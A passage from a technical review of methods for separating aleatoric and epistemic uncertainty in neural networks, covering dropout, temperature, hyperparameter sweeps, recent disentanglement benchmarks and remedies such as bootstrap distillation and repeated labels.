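| Dropout rate | Standard deviation of the noise | Dropout variance, formula | Dropout variance, measured | Variance of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 0.050 | 0.058 | 0.0003 |
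| 20% | 10 | 0.050 | 0.076 | 0.031 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.199 | 0.214 | 0.0003 |
| 50% | 10 | 0.199 | 0.249 | 0.031 |

When the noise grew, the uncertainty about the average rose a hundredfold, but the measured dropout variance rose by less than a third. The formula predicts no rise in this variance with noise. The small rise may have come from training, which probably left the parameters slightly unequal. Raising the dropout rate more than tripled the dropout variance.

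Larger networks behaved similarly, except when the last layer had an extra constant term and the correct output was constant. In that case, the constant term supplied the whole output, the other parameters went to zero, and the network's output showed no spread.

### Estimating the settings from data

The obvious response to Osband is to fit the dropout rate to the data. In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) call a fixed rate a degeneracy, because it leaves the network able to reduce its epistemic uncertainty only by shrinking its parameters. One option is to try several rates and keep the one with the best likelihood on held-out data. Their method instead adjusts the rate during training, which avoids a computationally intensive search and lets the spread of predictions fall as data accumulate. Osband and colleagues accept that this improves the approximation but point out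 that there is no guarantee of how quickly the error shrinks.

*Rate-In* (2024) sets the dropout rate by limiting how much information dropout removes, and reports that the final rate does not depend on the starting rate. The final rate does depend on the limit, a hyperparameter that the user chooses instead of the rate.

Whether a fixed dropout rate is acceptable depends on how the uncertainty scores will be used. In an active-learning experiment, *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) found that dropout compressed the mutual-information scores into a narrow range. These scores might still suffice for picking the highest-ranked point, but the method being tested depended on their values, so the experiment used another approximation.

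The noise level can also be set from the data. The appendix to *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* notes that Gaussian process users often optimise it. Wong-Toi and colleagues describe work in which Immer and others set the regularisation of both the mean and the noise by approximating the marginal likelihood.

Held-out likelihood scores only the total uncertainty, so a search could choose a dropout rate that is too high and a noise level that is too low, and the two errors would cancel. Repeating the search at several sample sizes makes this easier to detect, because the epistemic part should shrink as the sample grows, while the noise should not.

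### Temperature as a claim about labels

Classification has no noise variance to set, but a hyperparameter called the temperature, T, can serve a similar purpose. Bayesian inference multiplies the prior by the probability that the model gives each observed label. Tempering first raises each of those probabilities to the power 1/T. Kapoor and colleagues show that this is equivalent to seeing every label 1/T times, so setting a low temperature amounts to assuming that the labels are reliable.

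If the prior treats all possible class probabilities as equally likely, then after one label the model gives the observed class a probability of

(1 + 1/T) / (C + 1/T)

where C is the number of classes. With 100 classes and no tempering (T = 1), the model is only 2% confident in the label it has just seen. At T = 0.01 it is 50.5% confident. Real networks have more complicated priors, so these figures show the direction of the effect and not its exact size.

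Kapoor and colleagues argue that CIFAR-10 has almost no label noise, so a low temperature represents its noise more accurately than no tempering. In their CIFAR-10 tests, T = 0.001 gave the best accuracy. When they corrupted some of the labels, the best temperature changed with the amount of corruption, as expected if temperature expresses an assumption about noise. They also tried a different model, which lowers the starting counts of the unobserved classes instead of repeating the observed label. Without tempering, this model performed about as well on CIFAR-10 as the tempered one.

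Data augmentation can also change the assumed noise. It trains a network on altered copies of each photograph, such as flips and crops. The usual code averages the loss over the K possible copies, so each copy counts as 1/K of a label. If the predictions for the copies were unrelated, this would be the same as raising the temperature to K.

| Augmentation | Approximate number of copies | Best temperature |
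|---|---|---|
| Flips | 2 | 1 |
| Crops, with or without flips | 100 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| AugMix, a very varied set of changes | Not stated | 0.0001 or lower |

These results fit the explanation, but they also show that the best temperature does not measure label noise alone, because the labels were the same in every row. Kapoor and colleagues accept that tempering can compensate for many kinds of misspecification, including a poor prior.

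Tempering also affects epistemic uncertainty. Suppose nine of ten houses with one listing sold within a month. Ordinary inference gives parameters of 10 and 2, with an epistemic part of 0.038 nats. At T = 0.01 the parameters are 901 and 101. The noise is 0.326 nats, close to the entropy of a 90% chance, but the epistemic part falls to 0.0005 nats even though the data are the same ten houses.

### Running a sweep

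When nobody has worked out a setting's effect mathematically, a simulation can often identify it. *Concrete Dropout* describes a test of this kind, on synthetic data with known uncertainty and with varying amounts of data and sizes of model. The same approach works for λ or any other hyperparameter:

1. Take real inputs, such as house listings, and generate outcomes from a function you know plus noise whose variance you choose. Make a second version with a different noise variance.
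2. Choose at least three sample sizes, each ten times the last, and at least four values of λ on either side of the one you normally use. Write down whether the code sums or averages the errors.
3. Train at every combination with several random seeds, say ten. Vary the simulated dataset as well as the network's starting parameters. Four values of λ, three sizes and ten seeds make 120 training runs for each noise level.
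4. Continue each run until the loss stops falling. In evidential regression, the length of training changed the split, so a fixed stopping time could look like an effect of λ.
5. Plot reported noise against sample size on a logarithmic scale, with one line for each λ, a horizontal line at the true noise, and bars for the spread between seeds. Make similar plots of the epistemic part and the held-out loss.

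The test should use the same simulated datasets for every λ. In summed ridge regression with 100 data points, λ = 10 raises reported noise by about 0.008, while random variation between datasets changes it by about 0.035, so comparing λ values on different datasets would hide the effect. When both values are fitted to the same dataset, most of that variation cancels, and the difference in reported noise between λ = 10 and λ = 0 varies by only about 0.001 from one dataset to the next.

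Plotting each region separately also helps, because an average over all inputs can look right even when the model overestimates the noise for houseboats and underestimates it for terraces.

| Pattern | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The lines for all λ approach the true noise | Fading effect | Find the sample size at which they agree, and report a range of values below it |
| The lines level off at different heights | Lasting effect | If the code averages errors, repeat with λ proportional to 1/n. If the lines still differ, do not call the output data noise |
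| The lines agree with one another but not with the true noise | An error that λ does not control | Try a more flexible model |
| Reported noise barely changes when the true noise does | Noise assumption | Estimate the setting from the data |
| Runs with the same λ and sample size disagree widely | Unstable training, or a boundary like those in Wong-Toi and colleagues' grid | Use more seeds and move λ away from the boundary |
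| The epistemic part does not fall as data accumulate | A setting controls its size, as with a fixed dropout rate | Learn that setting, or use the score only for ranking |

The first sweep tests the method at a fixed λ. If you normally retune λ for each dataset, a second sweep with retuning would test the procedure you use.

An effect that fades slowly can look permanent. With λ = 10,000, summed ridge regression estimates the noise as 1.25, 1.23 and 1.08 at 10, 100 and 1,000 data points. The estimate would fall to 0.26 by 100,000 points, but someone who stopped at 1,000 might conclude that it had nearly levelled off. Including some small values of λ helps, because their effects fade with less data.

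You can also run the sweep on subsets of real data. The plot then has no line for the true noise, but it still shows whether different values of λ lead to the same answer.

### A stable number can still be wrong

A sweep over λ on real data would show no problem with the constant fitted to a sine wave. The best constant is already zero, so a penalty on it changes nothing. The model would report noise of 0.51 at every λ, although the true noise is 0.01.

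Adding noise to the real outcomes would not expose the error either, because the reported variance would rise by the correct amount even though its starting value was wrong. Noise with a variance of 0.04, for example, would raise it from 0.51 to 0.55.

Nodet and George divide a linear model's error into parts. A fitted prediction differs from the best possible linear prediction because of noise in the training labels, shrinkage caused by the penalty, and the interaction between misspecification and the sampled inputs. If the loss sums the errors and λ is fixed, all three fade as data accumulate, leaving only the gap between the best linear prediction and the truth, which ends up in the reported noise.

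A simulation can also miss the problem if the model can represent the function that generates the outcomes. A second simulation, using a function the model cannot fit exactly, such as one where prices jump at school-catchment boundaries, would show how much misfit goes into the model's noise estimate for that function. It would not show whether real house prices jump in the same way.

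## Checking the split against known noise

Suppose a model gives every house on two streets a 50% chance of selling within a month, and half the houses on each street do sell. On Ash Street, each sale is a toss-up. On Birch Street, the south-facing houses always sell and the others never do, but the model has not learned to use the direction given in the listing. A correct split would classify the uncertainty as entirely aleatoric on Ash Street and entirely epistemic on Birch Street. The model has the same likelihood and calibration on held-out sales from both streets, so neither score can show whether the split is right.

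Someone who sorted the Birch Street sales by direction would find the rule, but most missing rules are harder to guess. Repeated outcomes for the same input would help without any guessing. If ten houses with identical listings came up for sale on Birch Street, all ten would sell or none would, while on Ash Street about five would. But most datasets have only one outcome per input.

### Substitutes for the missing truth

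Researchers can check the split by simulating outcomes with noise they have chosen, collecting many labels for each input, or using a proxy task, which a good split should make easier. The proxy task is usually detecting unfamiliar inputs.

Simulation gives the exact noise, but only for an invented relationship. Noise in real data can be estimated from repeated labels, and the estimate improves with more labels. If 90% of people would call a photograph a cat, the share among 50 labels is typically off by about 4 percentage points, and the share among five labels by about 13. Annotators may also disagree about a blurred photograph of an animal that was certainly a cat, so their disagreement is the right measure of noise only if the model is meant to predict annotators' labels.

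Proxy tasks are easy to run and popular because they don't require knowing the true noise. But the ideal score for a proxy task may not be epistemic uncertainty. Paplhám and colleagues show that the best possible detector of unfamiliar inputs divides how common an input is among the unfamiliar data by how common it is among the training data. This ratio doesn't depend on the labels. If a training set grew a hundredfold with the same mix of photographs, epistemic uncertainty would fall, but the ratio would stay the same.

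### Two estimates in the same order

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh tested nineteen methods on thirteen tasks in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024). They used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Twelve of the methods produce a second-order distribution, so the entropy formula can split their uncertainty.

They measured how similarly the aleatoric and epistemic parts ranked the photographs. A rank correlation is 1 when two scores give the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods on ImageNet, and at least 0.88 for eleven of them on CIFAR-10. With scores this similar, a user could rarely find a photograph for which the model needed only more training data or only a clearer picture.

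Some correlation between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is unavoidable, because networks have less experience with ambiguous photographs, which are relatively rare in ImageNet. Mucsányi and colleagues put the unavoidable part at no more than 0.45 and attributed the rest to the formulas. But they obtained that figure by comparing human disagreement with the models' own epistemic estimates, so the true correlation could be higher if those estimates are poor.

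They also tested the two kinds of uncertainty separately. For noise, they compared each method's best score with the disagreement among human annotators on ImageNet, and nearly all the rank correlations fell between 0.37 and 0.46. For epistemic uncertainty, they used the proxy task of telling ordinary photographs from mildly corrupted copies. The best method was a detector based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input lies from the centre of a group of training examples, allowing for how their features vary together. The detector had been trained on corruptions of exactly the same severity as those in the test, and its advantage vanished at the next level of severity.

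The detector's score was unrelated to human disagreement. Mucsányi and colleagues paired it with an ordinary classifier's uncertainty and found a rank correlation of only 0.15 between the two. Separate scores can therefore avoid the overlap, although they do not add up to a total uncertainty.

### Changing one kind of uncertainty at a time

A low correlation between the estimates would not show that either was correct, and a high one might reflect the data. For this reason, de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested how each estimate responds when only one kind of true uncertainty changes. They set two requirements:

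- Consistency: each estimate rises and falls with the uncertainty it is meant to measure.
- Orthogonality: neither estimate follows the other kind of uncertainty when the two true quantities are unrelated.

Consistency alone is too easy. A method that reported total uncertainty under both names would pass, because the total rises with either part.

To change epistemic uncertainty, they trained classifiers on between 1% and 100% of the data. To change the noise, they shuffled between 0% and 100% of the labels. They could not observe the true uncertainties directly, so they used the loss of accuracy in each experiment as a stand-in. If r is the ordinary correlation coefficient, their error score is the average of four terms:

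- 1 − r(reported noise, accuracy lost to shuffled labels)
- 1 − r(epistemic estimate, accuracy lost to missing data)
- the size of r(reported noise, accuracy lost to missing data), ignoring its sign
- the size of r(epistemic estimate, accuracy lost to shuffled labels), ignoring its sign

A perfect method scores 0. A method that reports total uncertainty as both its aleatoric and epistemic estimates would score about 0.5, as would one whose estimates are unrelated to either kind of uncertainty.

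The table shows scores averaged over two image datasets, a dataset of wine measurements and a set of brain recordings. The "logit" split applies the variance formula to the raw outputs that a classifier turns into probabilities. DropConnect is a variant of dropout that switches off connections between units instead of the units themselves.

| Method | Entropy split | Logit split |
|---|---|---|
| Test-time dropout | 0.460 | 0.729 |
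| DropConnect | 0.459 | 0.564 |
| Flipout | 0.363 | 0.507 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.434 | 0.590 |

The entropy split was better than the logit split for every method. No average in the logit column is better than 0.5, which a method could get without separating the two kinds of uncertainty at all. Consistency was mostly good with the entropy split, so the remaining error came largely from poor orthogonality.

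De Jong and colleagues conclude that ensembles with the entropy split are the best method, but Flipout has a lower average error and did better on three of the four datasets. Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori had advised against Flipout after testing it without its prior, while de Jong and colleagues kept the prior. Flipout's better result fits the suspicion that the missing prior caused its earlier poor performance, though the datasets and networks also differed.

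Averaging the four terms can hide a near-complete failure in one of them. An ensemble trained on ImageNet scored 0.248, the lowest figure in the paper. Its third term was 0.947 and the other three were below 0.03, so the noise estimate changed almost in step with accuracy as the amount of training data changed. The epistemic estimate met both requirements, but the noise estimate failed one of them almost completely.

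De Jong and colleagues also fine-tuned three copies of an ImageNet-pretrained network on CIFAR-10. This ensemble had an error of 0.545, compared with 0.332 for an ensemble trained from scratch. Its epistemic estimates were very small, and its noise estimate fell as the training set grew, whereas the noise estimate of the ensemble trained from scratch rose.

The size of this effect is uncertain. Their main comparison reports 0.415 for an ensemble trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, which would shrink the gap from 0.21 to 0.13. The fine-tuned networks also started from the same weights, so their predictions were likely to differ less. Even so, a test of a model trained from scratch is weak evidence about a fine-tuned one.

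The second experiment assumes that shuffling labels leaves epistemic uncertainty roughly unchanged, but whether it should depends on how that uncertainty is measured. If haggling has a variance of 25, the average of 25 sale prices has a variance of 1. If the haggling variance rises to 100, the variance of the average rises to 4, because noisier prices give less information about the typical price. Mutual information can stay about the same when noise increases. After 100 houses with the same listing, it is about 0.005 nats whether 90 of them sold or 50 did. The experiment is therefore fairer to the entropy split than to a split based on variance.

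De Jong and colleagues acknowledge two other limits of the score, which assumes a linear relationship between uncertainty and accuracy and uses averages over whole datasets. A method that gave every photograph in a dataset the same two uncertainty estimates could score perfectly but wouldn't help decide which photographs to send to a person. They also found that the dropout rate could substantially change how well the epistemic estimate met both requirements, so a good score applies only to the setting tested.

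### Posterior risk as a target

Checking individual inputs requires a true value for each one. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Risk View of Uncertainty*, propose posterior risk, the loss you should expect from a particular model's prediction, averaged over all the true functions that remain plausible given the training data. For squared error it has three parts:

posterior risk = noise variance + variance of the plausible functions + (prediction − their average)²

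Suppose haggling adds a variance of 25 to a house's sale price, with prices in thousands of pounds. Given past sales, the plausible typical prices for its listing average 300 with a standard deviation of 3, and the model predicts 304. The posterior risk is 25 + 3² + (304 − 300)² = 50. The first term is aleatoric and the other two are epistemic, so half the risk is epistemic.

Two common definitions of epistemic uncertainty would give other answers. Counting only the spread of plausible functions gives 9 and ignores the model's error. Counting only the squared distance from the truth gives 1 if the typical price is 303, which understates the uncertainty because the prediction was close partly by chance. The reference distributions that Jürgens, Jiménez and their colleagues built by retraining networks instead measure how much predictions would change with a fresh dataset.

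Nobody knows the plausible functions for real house prices, so Wizgall and colleagues built tasks in which they could calculate them:

1. Take the inputs of a real dataset and discard its outcomes.
2. Draw a true function from a known prior, made of Gaussian processes, sums of decision trees or small neural networks.
3. Add noise whose variance at every input is known.
4. Update the same prior on the training sample. The result is the correct distribution over plausible functions, because the true function came from that prior.
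5. Train each method on the sample alone, then compare its two outputs with the targets at new inputs.

The experiments combined 13 datasets, three priors, four noise patterns and two ways of sampling the training inputs, one of which left out the outermost fifth of the data. This gave 312 tasks, each repeated with ten random seeds. The true function fell inside the 90% intervals about 90% of the time, as expected if the calculations were correct.

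Across 17 methods, the rank correlation with the target ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty. The two methods that did best on both were a model with one Gaussian process for the function and a second for the noise, and SNGP-Het, which combines an approximate Gaussian process with a network built to keep dissimilar inputs apart. An evidential network and a method that trains a second network to predict the first one's errors did worst on epistemic uncertainty.

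Every method's epistemic output tracked the variance of the plausible functions better than it tracked the full epistemic target. This is unsurprising, since most of the methods are designed to estimate only that variance, and a model that could estimate how far its prediction was from the ideal one could correct it. Posterior risk is a good standard for how much a deployed model's predictions could improve, but a low score against it does not always mean that a method failed to estimate what it was designed to estimate.

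Rank correlations also don't measure whether the noise estimates are the right size. A method that reported ten times the true noise everywhere would still have a correlation of 1. The results can help someone choose which houses to investigate first, but a lender setting reserves in pounds would need to check the amounts separately.

### How correlated the estimates should be

Because the true values were available, Wizgall and colleagues could compare the true noise with the true variance of the plausible functions, and they found an average rank correlation of 0.42. Noisy outcomes constrain the function less, as in the haggling example, so a method that estimated both parts exactly would produce correlated estimates. De Jong and colleagues state the same point as a theorem.

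Correlated estimates alone therefore don't prove that the split is bad. Wizgall and colleagues subtract the true correlation from the estimated one and call the difference excess entanglement. NGBoost-NIG, which uses boosted decision trees to output the four parameters of deep evidential regression, had an estimated correlation of 1.00 and a true correlation of 0.42, so its excess entanglement was +0.58. Its aleatoric and epistemic estimates ranked the inputs identically. The method divides the aleatoric estimate by ν to get the epistemic one, and ν evidently varied too little to change the order.

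| Method | Correlation between its two outputs | Excess, using variance of plausible functions | Excess, using full epistemic target |
|---|---|---|---|
| NGBoost-NIG | 1.00 | +0.58 | +0.71 |
| Evidential network | 0.57 | +0.15 | +0.35 |
| Two Gaussian processes | 0.51 | +0.09 | +0.21 |
| Test-time dropout | 0.50 | +0.08 | +0.24 |
| Ensemble | 0.36 | −0.07 | +0.10 |

The excess depends on the definition of epistemic uncertainty. With the full target, the true correlation is lower, between 0.14 and 0.31 depending on the method, so every method in the table looks worse. A small excess doesn't prove that a method is good, since random numbers would score −0.42 in the third column.

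The true correlation can be much higher on other data. Paplhám and colleagues measured it at 0.87 on CIFAR-10 test photographs with about fifty human labels each, using the networks' actual excess error as the epistemic part. That is very close to the 0.88 that Mucsányi and colleagues had treated as a failure on the same photographs. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the definitions and networks differ, but their closeness makes the CIFAR-10 result much weaker evidence of a fault. For ImageNet, the experiment by de Jong and colleagues is better evidence, because the reported noise changed with the amount of training data.

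### Which modelling choices mattered

The order of the methods was fairly stable in Wizgall and colleagues' benchmark. For epistemic uncertainty, agreement between rankings, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.81 across the three priors, 0.94 across noise patterns and 0.98 across the two ways of sampling. The best three and worst two methods were the same under every prior. However, tree-based methods ranked about four places higher when the true function was a sum of trees, and the others gained about one place from a matching prior.

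Smaller choices changed the split itself. A network can describe a bell curve by its mean and variance, or by two "natural parameters" from which the mean and variance follow. Both methods can describe the same bell curves, yet switching to natural parameters raised the correlation between an ensemble's aleatoric and epistemic estimates from 0.36 to 0.53. This may be because the mean then equals one natural parameter multiplied by the variance, so the same disagreement about that parameter produces a larger disagreement about the mean where reported noise is high. Wizgall and colleagues proposed this explanation only after seeing the result, and the switch did not have the same effect on dropout.

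They also tried spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch the distances between inputs. An unconstrained network can map an unfamiliar input onto the same internal features as a training example, and no later step can then distinguish the two. For four methods that estimate epistemic uncertainty from a single network's features, spectral normalisation improved the rank correlation with the target by 0.10 to 0.11. They included strong weight decay to test whether any regulariser would work as well, and it gave at most half that gain. Ensembles and dropout barely benefited from spectral normalisation, and one other method got worse.

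The number of predictions also matters. Wizgall and colleagues calculate that estimating a variance from ten draws adds enough random error to limit the achievable rank correlation to about 0.7, compared with 0.97 for 128 draws. An ensemble of ten is therefore at a disadvantage even if its members disagree for the right reasons.

The benchmark uses settings chosen for each method and task by held-out likelihood, so it measures how good the split is after ordinary tuning, which does not reward a correct split. It does not isolate the effect of λ on reported noise as the sample grows, so it can't replace the sweep over λ and sample size.

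### Red wine and white wine

Wizgall and colleagues next checked whether they would have picked the same methods by testing how well each one detects unfamiliar inputs. They trained each method on chemical measurements of white wines, then used its epistemic output to tell red wines from new white ones.

The proxy's ranking of methods had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the ranking in the main benchmark. But most red wines lie far from the white ones in these measurements, and Mahalanobis distance alone, with no model of the outcome, reached an AUROC of 0.982, which no method beat.

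They then kept only red and white wines at matching distances from the training data, about 134 of each. These reds still differed from the whites in their combinations of features, such as low sulphur dioxide with high acidity, and a classifier trained to tell the colours apart reached 0.954.

| Score | AUROC, all wines | AUROC, matched wines |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.968 | 0.666 |
| Two Gaussian processes | 0.979 | 0.534 |
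| SNGP-Het | 0.976 | 0.547 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.982 | 0.537 |

The ensemble was now the best detector, and the rank correlation with the main benchmark fell to 0.28. When Wizgall and colleagues ranked the methods by how well they followed the variance of the plausible functions, the correlation fell to about zero.

In the tasks with an exact solution, the true epistemic variance was 1.36 times as high for the matched reds as for the matched whites. The ensemble's estimate was 1.49 times as high for the reds, while the two Gaussian processes' estimates were almost no higher. Among the white wines, however, the Gaussian processes followed the true variance far more closely than the ensemble did, even after allowing for distance. Someone who used only the matched test would have chosen the ensemble, which was worse at ranking familiar wines.

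This is one pair of datasets with few matched wines, so it can't show how often such reversals happen. It does show that one good detection score isn't enough to establish that an epistemic estimate is good.

### Tests with many human labels

Paplhám and colleagues found the same mismatch on photographs. They compared fourteen methods using regret, the amount by which a model's expected loss on an input exceeds that of a predictor that uses the true label distribution. They estimated the regret on each photograph by using about fifty labels to approximate that distribution.

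The ranking of methods by how well they identified regret stayed almost the same with a different random seed, with a correlation of 0.93. The correlation between that ranking and the ranking by detection of unfamiliar images was only 0.18 when those images resembled the training data and 0.04 when they did not. The two rankings agreed better when the task was judging people's ages from photographs, with correlations of 0.64 and 0.47.

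Active learning was no better as a proxy. Paplhám and colleagues chose which photographs to label by true regret on the datasets where they could, but choosing by scores such as the entropy of the prediction generally worked better. On a suite of specialised image collections, including plankton and tree species, choosing by true regret was about as good as choosing at random, or worse. A model can be badly wrong about an unusual photograph even when labelling it would do little to improve predictions on the others.

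Paplhám and colleagues conclude that current datasets can rarely test a split, even when they have repeated labels. On most of the repeated-label datasets, the photographs with the highest regret also had the highest total error, so a single score could work nearly as well as a correct split. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between regret and total error was 0.99. On the two datasets where regret and total error clearly differed, the best combination of a method's two estimates came only 4% and 9% closer to the ideal than its best single estimate.

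Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, used expert disagreement over which pixels in a medical image belong to, say, a tumour to check the split. They compared 19 combinations of methods on lung scans, throat scans and photographs of the eye, each image marked by four or five experts. Aleatoric uncertainty should best predict where the experts disagree, epistemic uncertainty should best detect unfamiliar images, and total uncertainty should be best for calibration.

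Their "entanglement proxy" measures whether the uncertainty estimate expected to perform better on a task does so. It runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when the two estimates perform equally well. If epistemic uncertainty detects unfamiliar images with an AUROC of 0.8 and aleatoric uncertainty with 0.6, the proxy is 0.18. Christensen and colleagues warn that it does not directly measure dependence between the two estimates and that the task or model size can affect it.

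The expected score did best in most cases. Ensembles generally gave the best results, and an ensemble of five ordinary networks was the best choice overall, ahead of more elaborate models of the noise. In every combination with a separate epistemic method, though, the average epistemic part was less than a fifth of the aleatoric part. Christensen and colleagues call this epistemic collapse and suspect that it causes some of the entanglement. Their tests can't measure how much of the epistemic part is missing because they have no true value to compare it with. Multiplying it by a constant did not help.

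They also criticise an earlier benchmark that simulated noise by randomly flipping labels in street scenes, because a simple hand-written rule could describe that noise perfectly. A similar criticism applies to the shuffled labels in de Jong and colleagues' experiments. Real ambiguity depends on the image. In the lung scans, for instance, the experts disagreed mostly about whether there was a nodule at all.

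### Reading a paper that claims a clean split

- Find the definition of epistemic uncertainty behind the test. The variance of plausible functions, a model's excess error and the spread of retrained models can rank the same methods differently.
- Check where the true noise came from. For a simulation, look at whether the models could represent the true function exactly. For human labels, look at how many there are per input.
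- Look for separate changes in the noise and the amount of data, with all four correlations reported. An average can hide one that failed.
- Compare the correlation between the two estimates with the correlation between the true quantities on the same data. A high or low figure means little alone.
- See whether the test covers individual inputs or only dataset averages, and whether it checks the size of the estimates as well as their order.
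- If the evidence is detection of unfamiliar inputs, look for several kinds of shift and a comparison with plain distance from the training data.
- Note the settings, including λ, the dropout rate, the number of ensemble members and whether the networks were fine-tuned, and look for results at other values and sample sizes.

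## Choosing a remedy, or doing without the split

If a split fails these checks, tuning λ rarely repairs it, because λ doesn't change how much can be learned from one label per input. Researchers have instead proposed using variation between models, calibrating on held-out data, giving the two kinds of uncertainty separate outputs, or collecting more labels for the same input. Only collecting more labels measures the noise without relying on the model.

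### Training on different samples

Evidential classifiers learn much the same epistemic uncertainty however much data they train on, because λ fixes the target. Shen and colleagues trace this to the use of a single trained model, which leaves nothing in the method that could vary less as data accumulate. Their remedy, bootstrap distillation, replaces the target:

1. Draw several random subsets of the training data and train an ordinary classifier on each.
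2. Train one evidential network to output, for each training input, the Dirichlet distribution that best fits the classifiers' predictions.

Suppose 90% of houses with a certain listing sell within a month, and each classifier learns the share that did so in its own random half of the records. With 100 records, their estimates have a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, and with 10,000 records about 0.3. The evidential loss at λ = 0.1 is minimized at a standard deviation of about 10 points in both cases.

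Shen and colleagues found that bootstrap distillation was among the best methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at detecting unfamiliar images and wrong predictions. They also found that its epistemic uncertainty responded properly to the amount of data. An older method, which distils an ensemble whose members all train on the same data, also did well, so the scores are better evidence for copying real disagreement between classifiers than for resampling in particular. The distilled network is fast to run, but it requires training all the classifiers first.

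The size of the subsets is a new hyperparameter. For a simple average, if each subset is a fraction f of the data, the variance between subsets is (1 − f)/f times the true sampling variance. Half-size subsets therefore give the correct variance, while subsets of 80% give a quarter of it. The estimate shrinks as data accumulate if the subsets grow with the dataset, but levels off if they stay at a fixed size, such as 1,000 examples each.

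Resampling also can't reveal an error that all the models share, as with the constant fitted to a sine wave.

### Rescaling both parts

An ensemble's disagreement depends on settings such as the learning rate and weight decay, which people usually choose for accuracy. *JUCAL* corrects the result afterwards with two constants. It works on each classifier's logits, or raw outputs:

new logit = [average logit + c₂ × (classifier's logit − average logit)] / c₁

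Raising c₁ makes every classifier less confident, which mainly increases the aleatoric part. Raising c₂ pushes the classifiers further apart, which mainly increases the epistemic part. A search picks the pair of values that maximizes the likelihood of held-out data under the averaged prediction.

The paper tested this on ensembles of fine-tuned language models for six text-classification tasks. The fine-tuning had taken 3,800 GPU hours, while the rescaling took a few minutes on ordinary processors. Rescaling improved the negative log-likelihood by up to 15%, and a rescaled ensemble of five often beat an ensemble of 50 that had only one constant. When the training data grew tenfold, the epistemic part fell on all six tasks for ensembles of 50 and on five for ensembles of five. The aleatoric part did not fall consistently.

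Held-out labels can determine both constants without determining the split. Suppose an ensemble of two classifiers predicts a 90% chance of sale for every house with listing A, and 90% of them sell. For listing B, the classifiers predict 50% and 98%, averaging 74%, but only 56% of those houses sell. The labels for listing A set c₁ to 1. The labels for listing B then set c₂ to 2, which changes the two predictions to 12% and 99.8% and their average to 56%.

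| Listing B | Total, in nats | Reported noise | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before rescaling | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| After rescaling | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.50 |

The total is now right, but we can't check the split against the held-out sales. They would look the same if every house with listing B had a 56% chance of selling, so that the true noise was 0.69 nats, or if 56% of those houses were certain to sell and the rest certain not to, so that it was zero. The split in the last row depends on assuming that the classifiers' disagreement is too small by the same factor everywhere.

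Rescaling also doesn't help where the classifiers agree. If they all output 50% for Birch Street, where whether a house sells depends on its direction, every logit is zero and stays zero for any c₁ and c₂.

### Separate outputs with separate targets

Another approach is to train a separate output for each kind of uncertainty. Two 2026 papers do this in concept bottleneck models. These models first predict readable attributes of an input, such as whether a restaurant review praises the service, and then predict the final label from those attributes.

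In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026) estimate epistemic uncertainty from the disagreement among several small networks attached to one language model. A separate output learns to predict how much human annotators disagree. On restaurant reviews, the aleatoric score from a version built on a small language model had a correlation of 0.74 with how often annotators marked an attribute "unknown", compared with 0.35 for an ordinary ensemble. The correlation between epistemic uncertainty and mistakes rose only from 0.20 to 0.25. The large gain was therefore in the output trained on annotators' disagreement.

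In *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models*, Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues (2026) give each type of uncertainty its own parameters and target. The aleatoric target is the entropy of the annotators' labels. If three of five annotators call an attribute positive and two call it unknown, the target is 0.67 nats. The epistemic target is the size of the model's error on the attribute. They prove that training one output does not alter the other, but acknowledge that this does not guarantee that either output represents the right kind of uncertainty.

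The correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates fell to about zero, compared with more than 0.7 for the other methods. That alone is weak evidence that the split is correct, because the true uncertainties are often correlated. The epistemic training target also contains label noise. Suppose half of all competent annotators would say that a review praises the service. A model that correctly outputs 50% is off by 0.5 whether the recorded label is yes or no. Training therefore pushes its epistemic output toward a high value, although the model has nothing left to learn about that review.

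The aleatoric target requires several labels for each attribute of each training input, and it is too low on average when there are only a few. When annotators split evenly between two answers, the true entropy is 0.69 nats, but the entropy computed from five labels averages 0.58, and from two labels 0.35. Someone who can collect enough labels to avoid this error can use them more directly.

### Why a second label helps

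Suppose one bag holds only fair coins and another holds trick coins, half with two heads and half with two tails, and nobody can tell which is which by looking. If you toss every coin once, about half land heads in either bag. If you toss every coin twice, the two tosses match half the time for the fair coins and every time for the trick coins.

Let q be a coin's chance of landing heads. Across a bag,

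chance of two heads − (chance of one head)² = variance of q

chance of heads then tails = average of q(1 − q)

For someone who can't tell the coins apart, the variance of q is the epistemic part of the variance split, and the average of q(1 − q) is the aleatoric part. Tossing each coin twice measures both directly.

| Bag | Heads on one toss | Two tosses match | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
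| Fair coins | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| Trick coins | 50% | 100% | 0 | 0.25 |
| Every bias equally common | 50% | 67% | 0.17 | 0.08 |

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical version. A model assigns a 50% chance that the bone needs a cast to every X-ray in a group. The scans may all be ambiguous, or half may clearly show a bone that needs a cast and half clearly show one that doesn't. One doctor's opinion per scan isn't enough to distinguish these cases, but two independent opinions are.

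The two doctors' opinions have to be independent. If the second doctor has read the first one's notes, the two will agree too often, and some of the noise will look like something the model failed to learn.

### Learning from pairs

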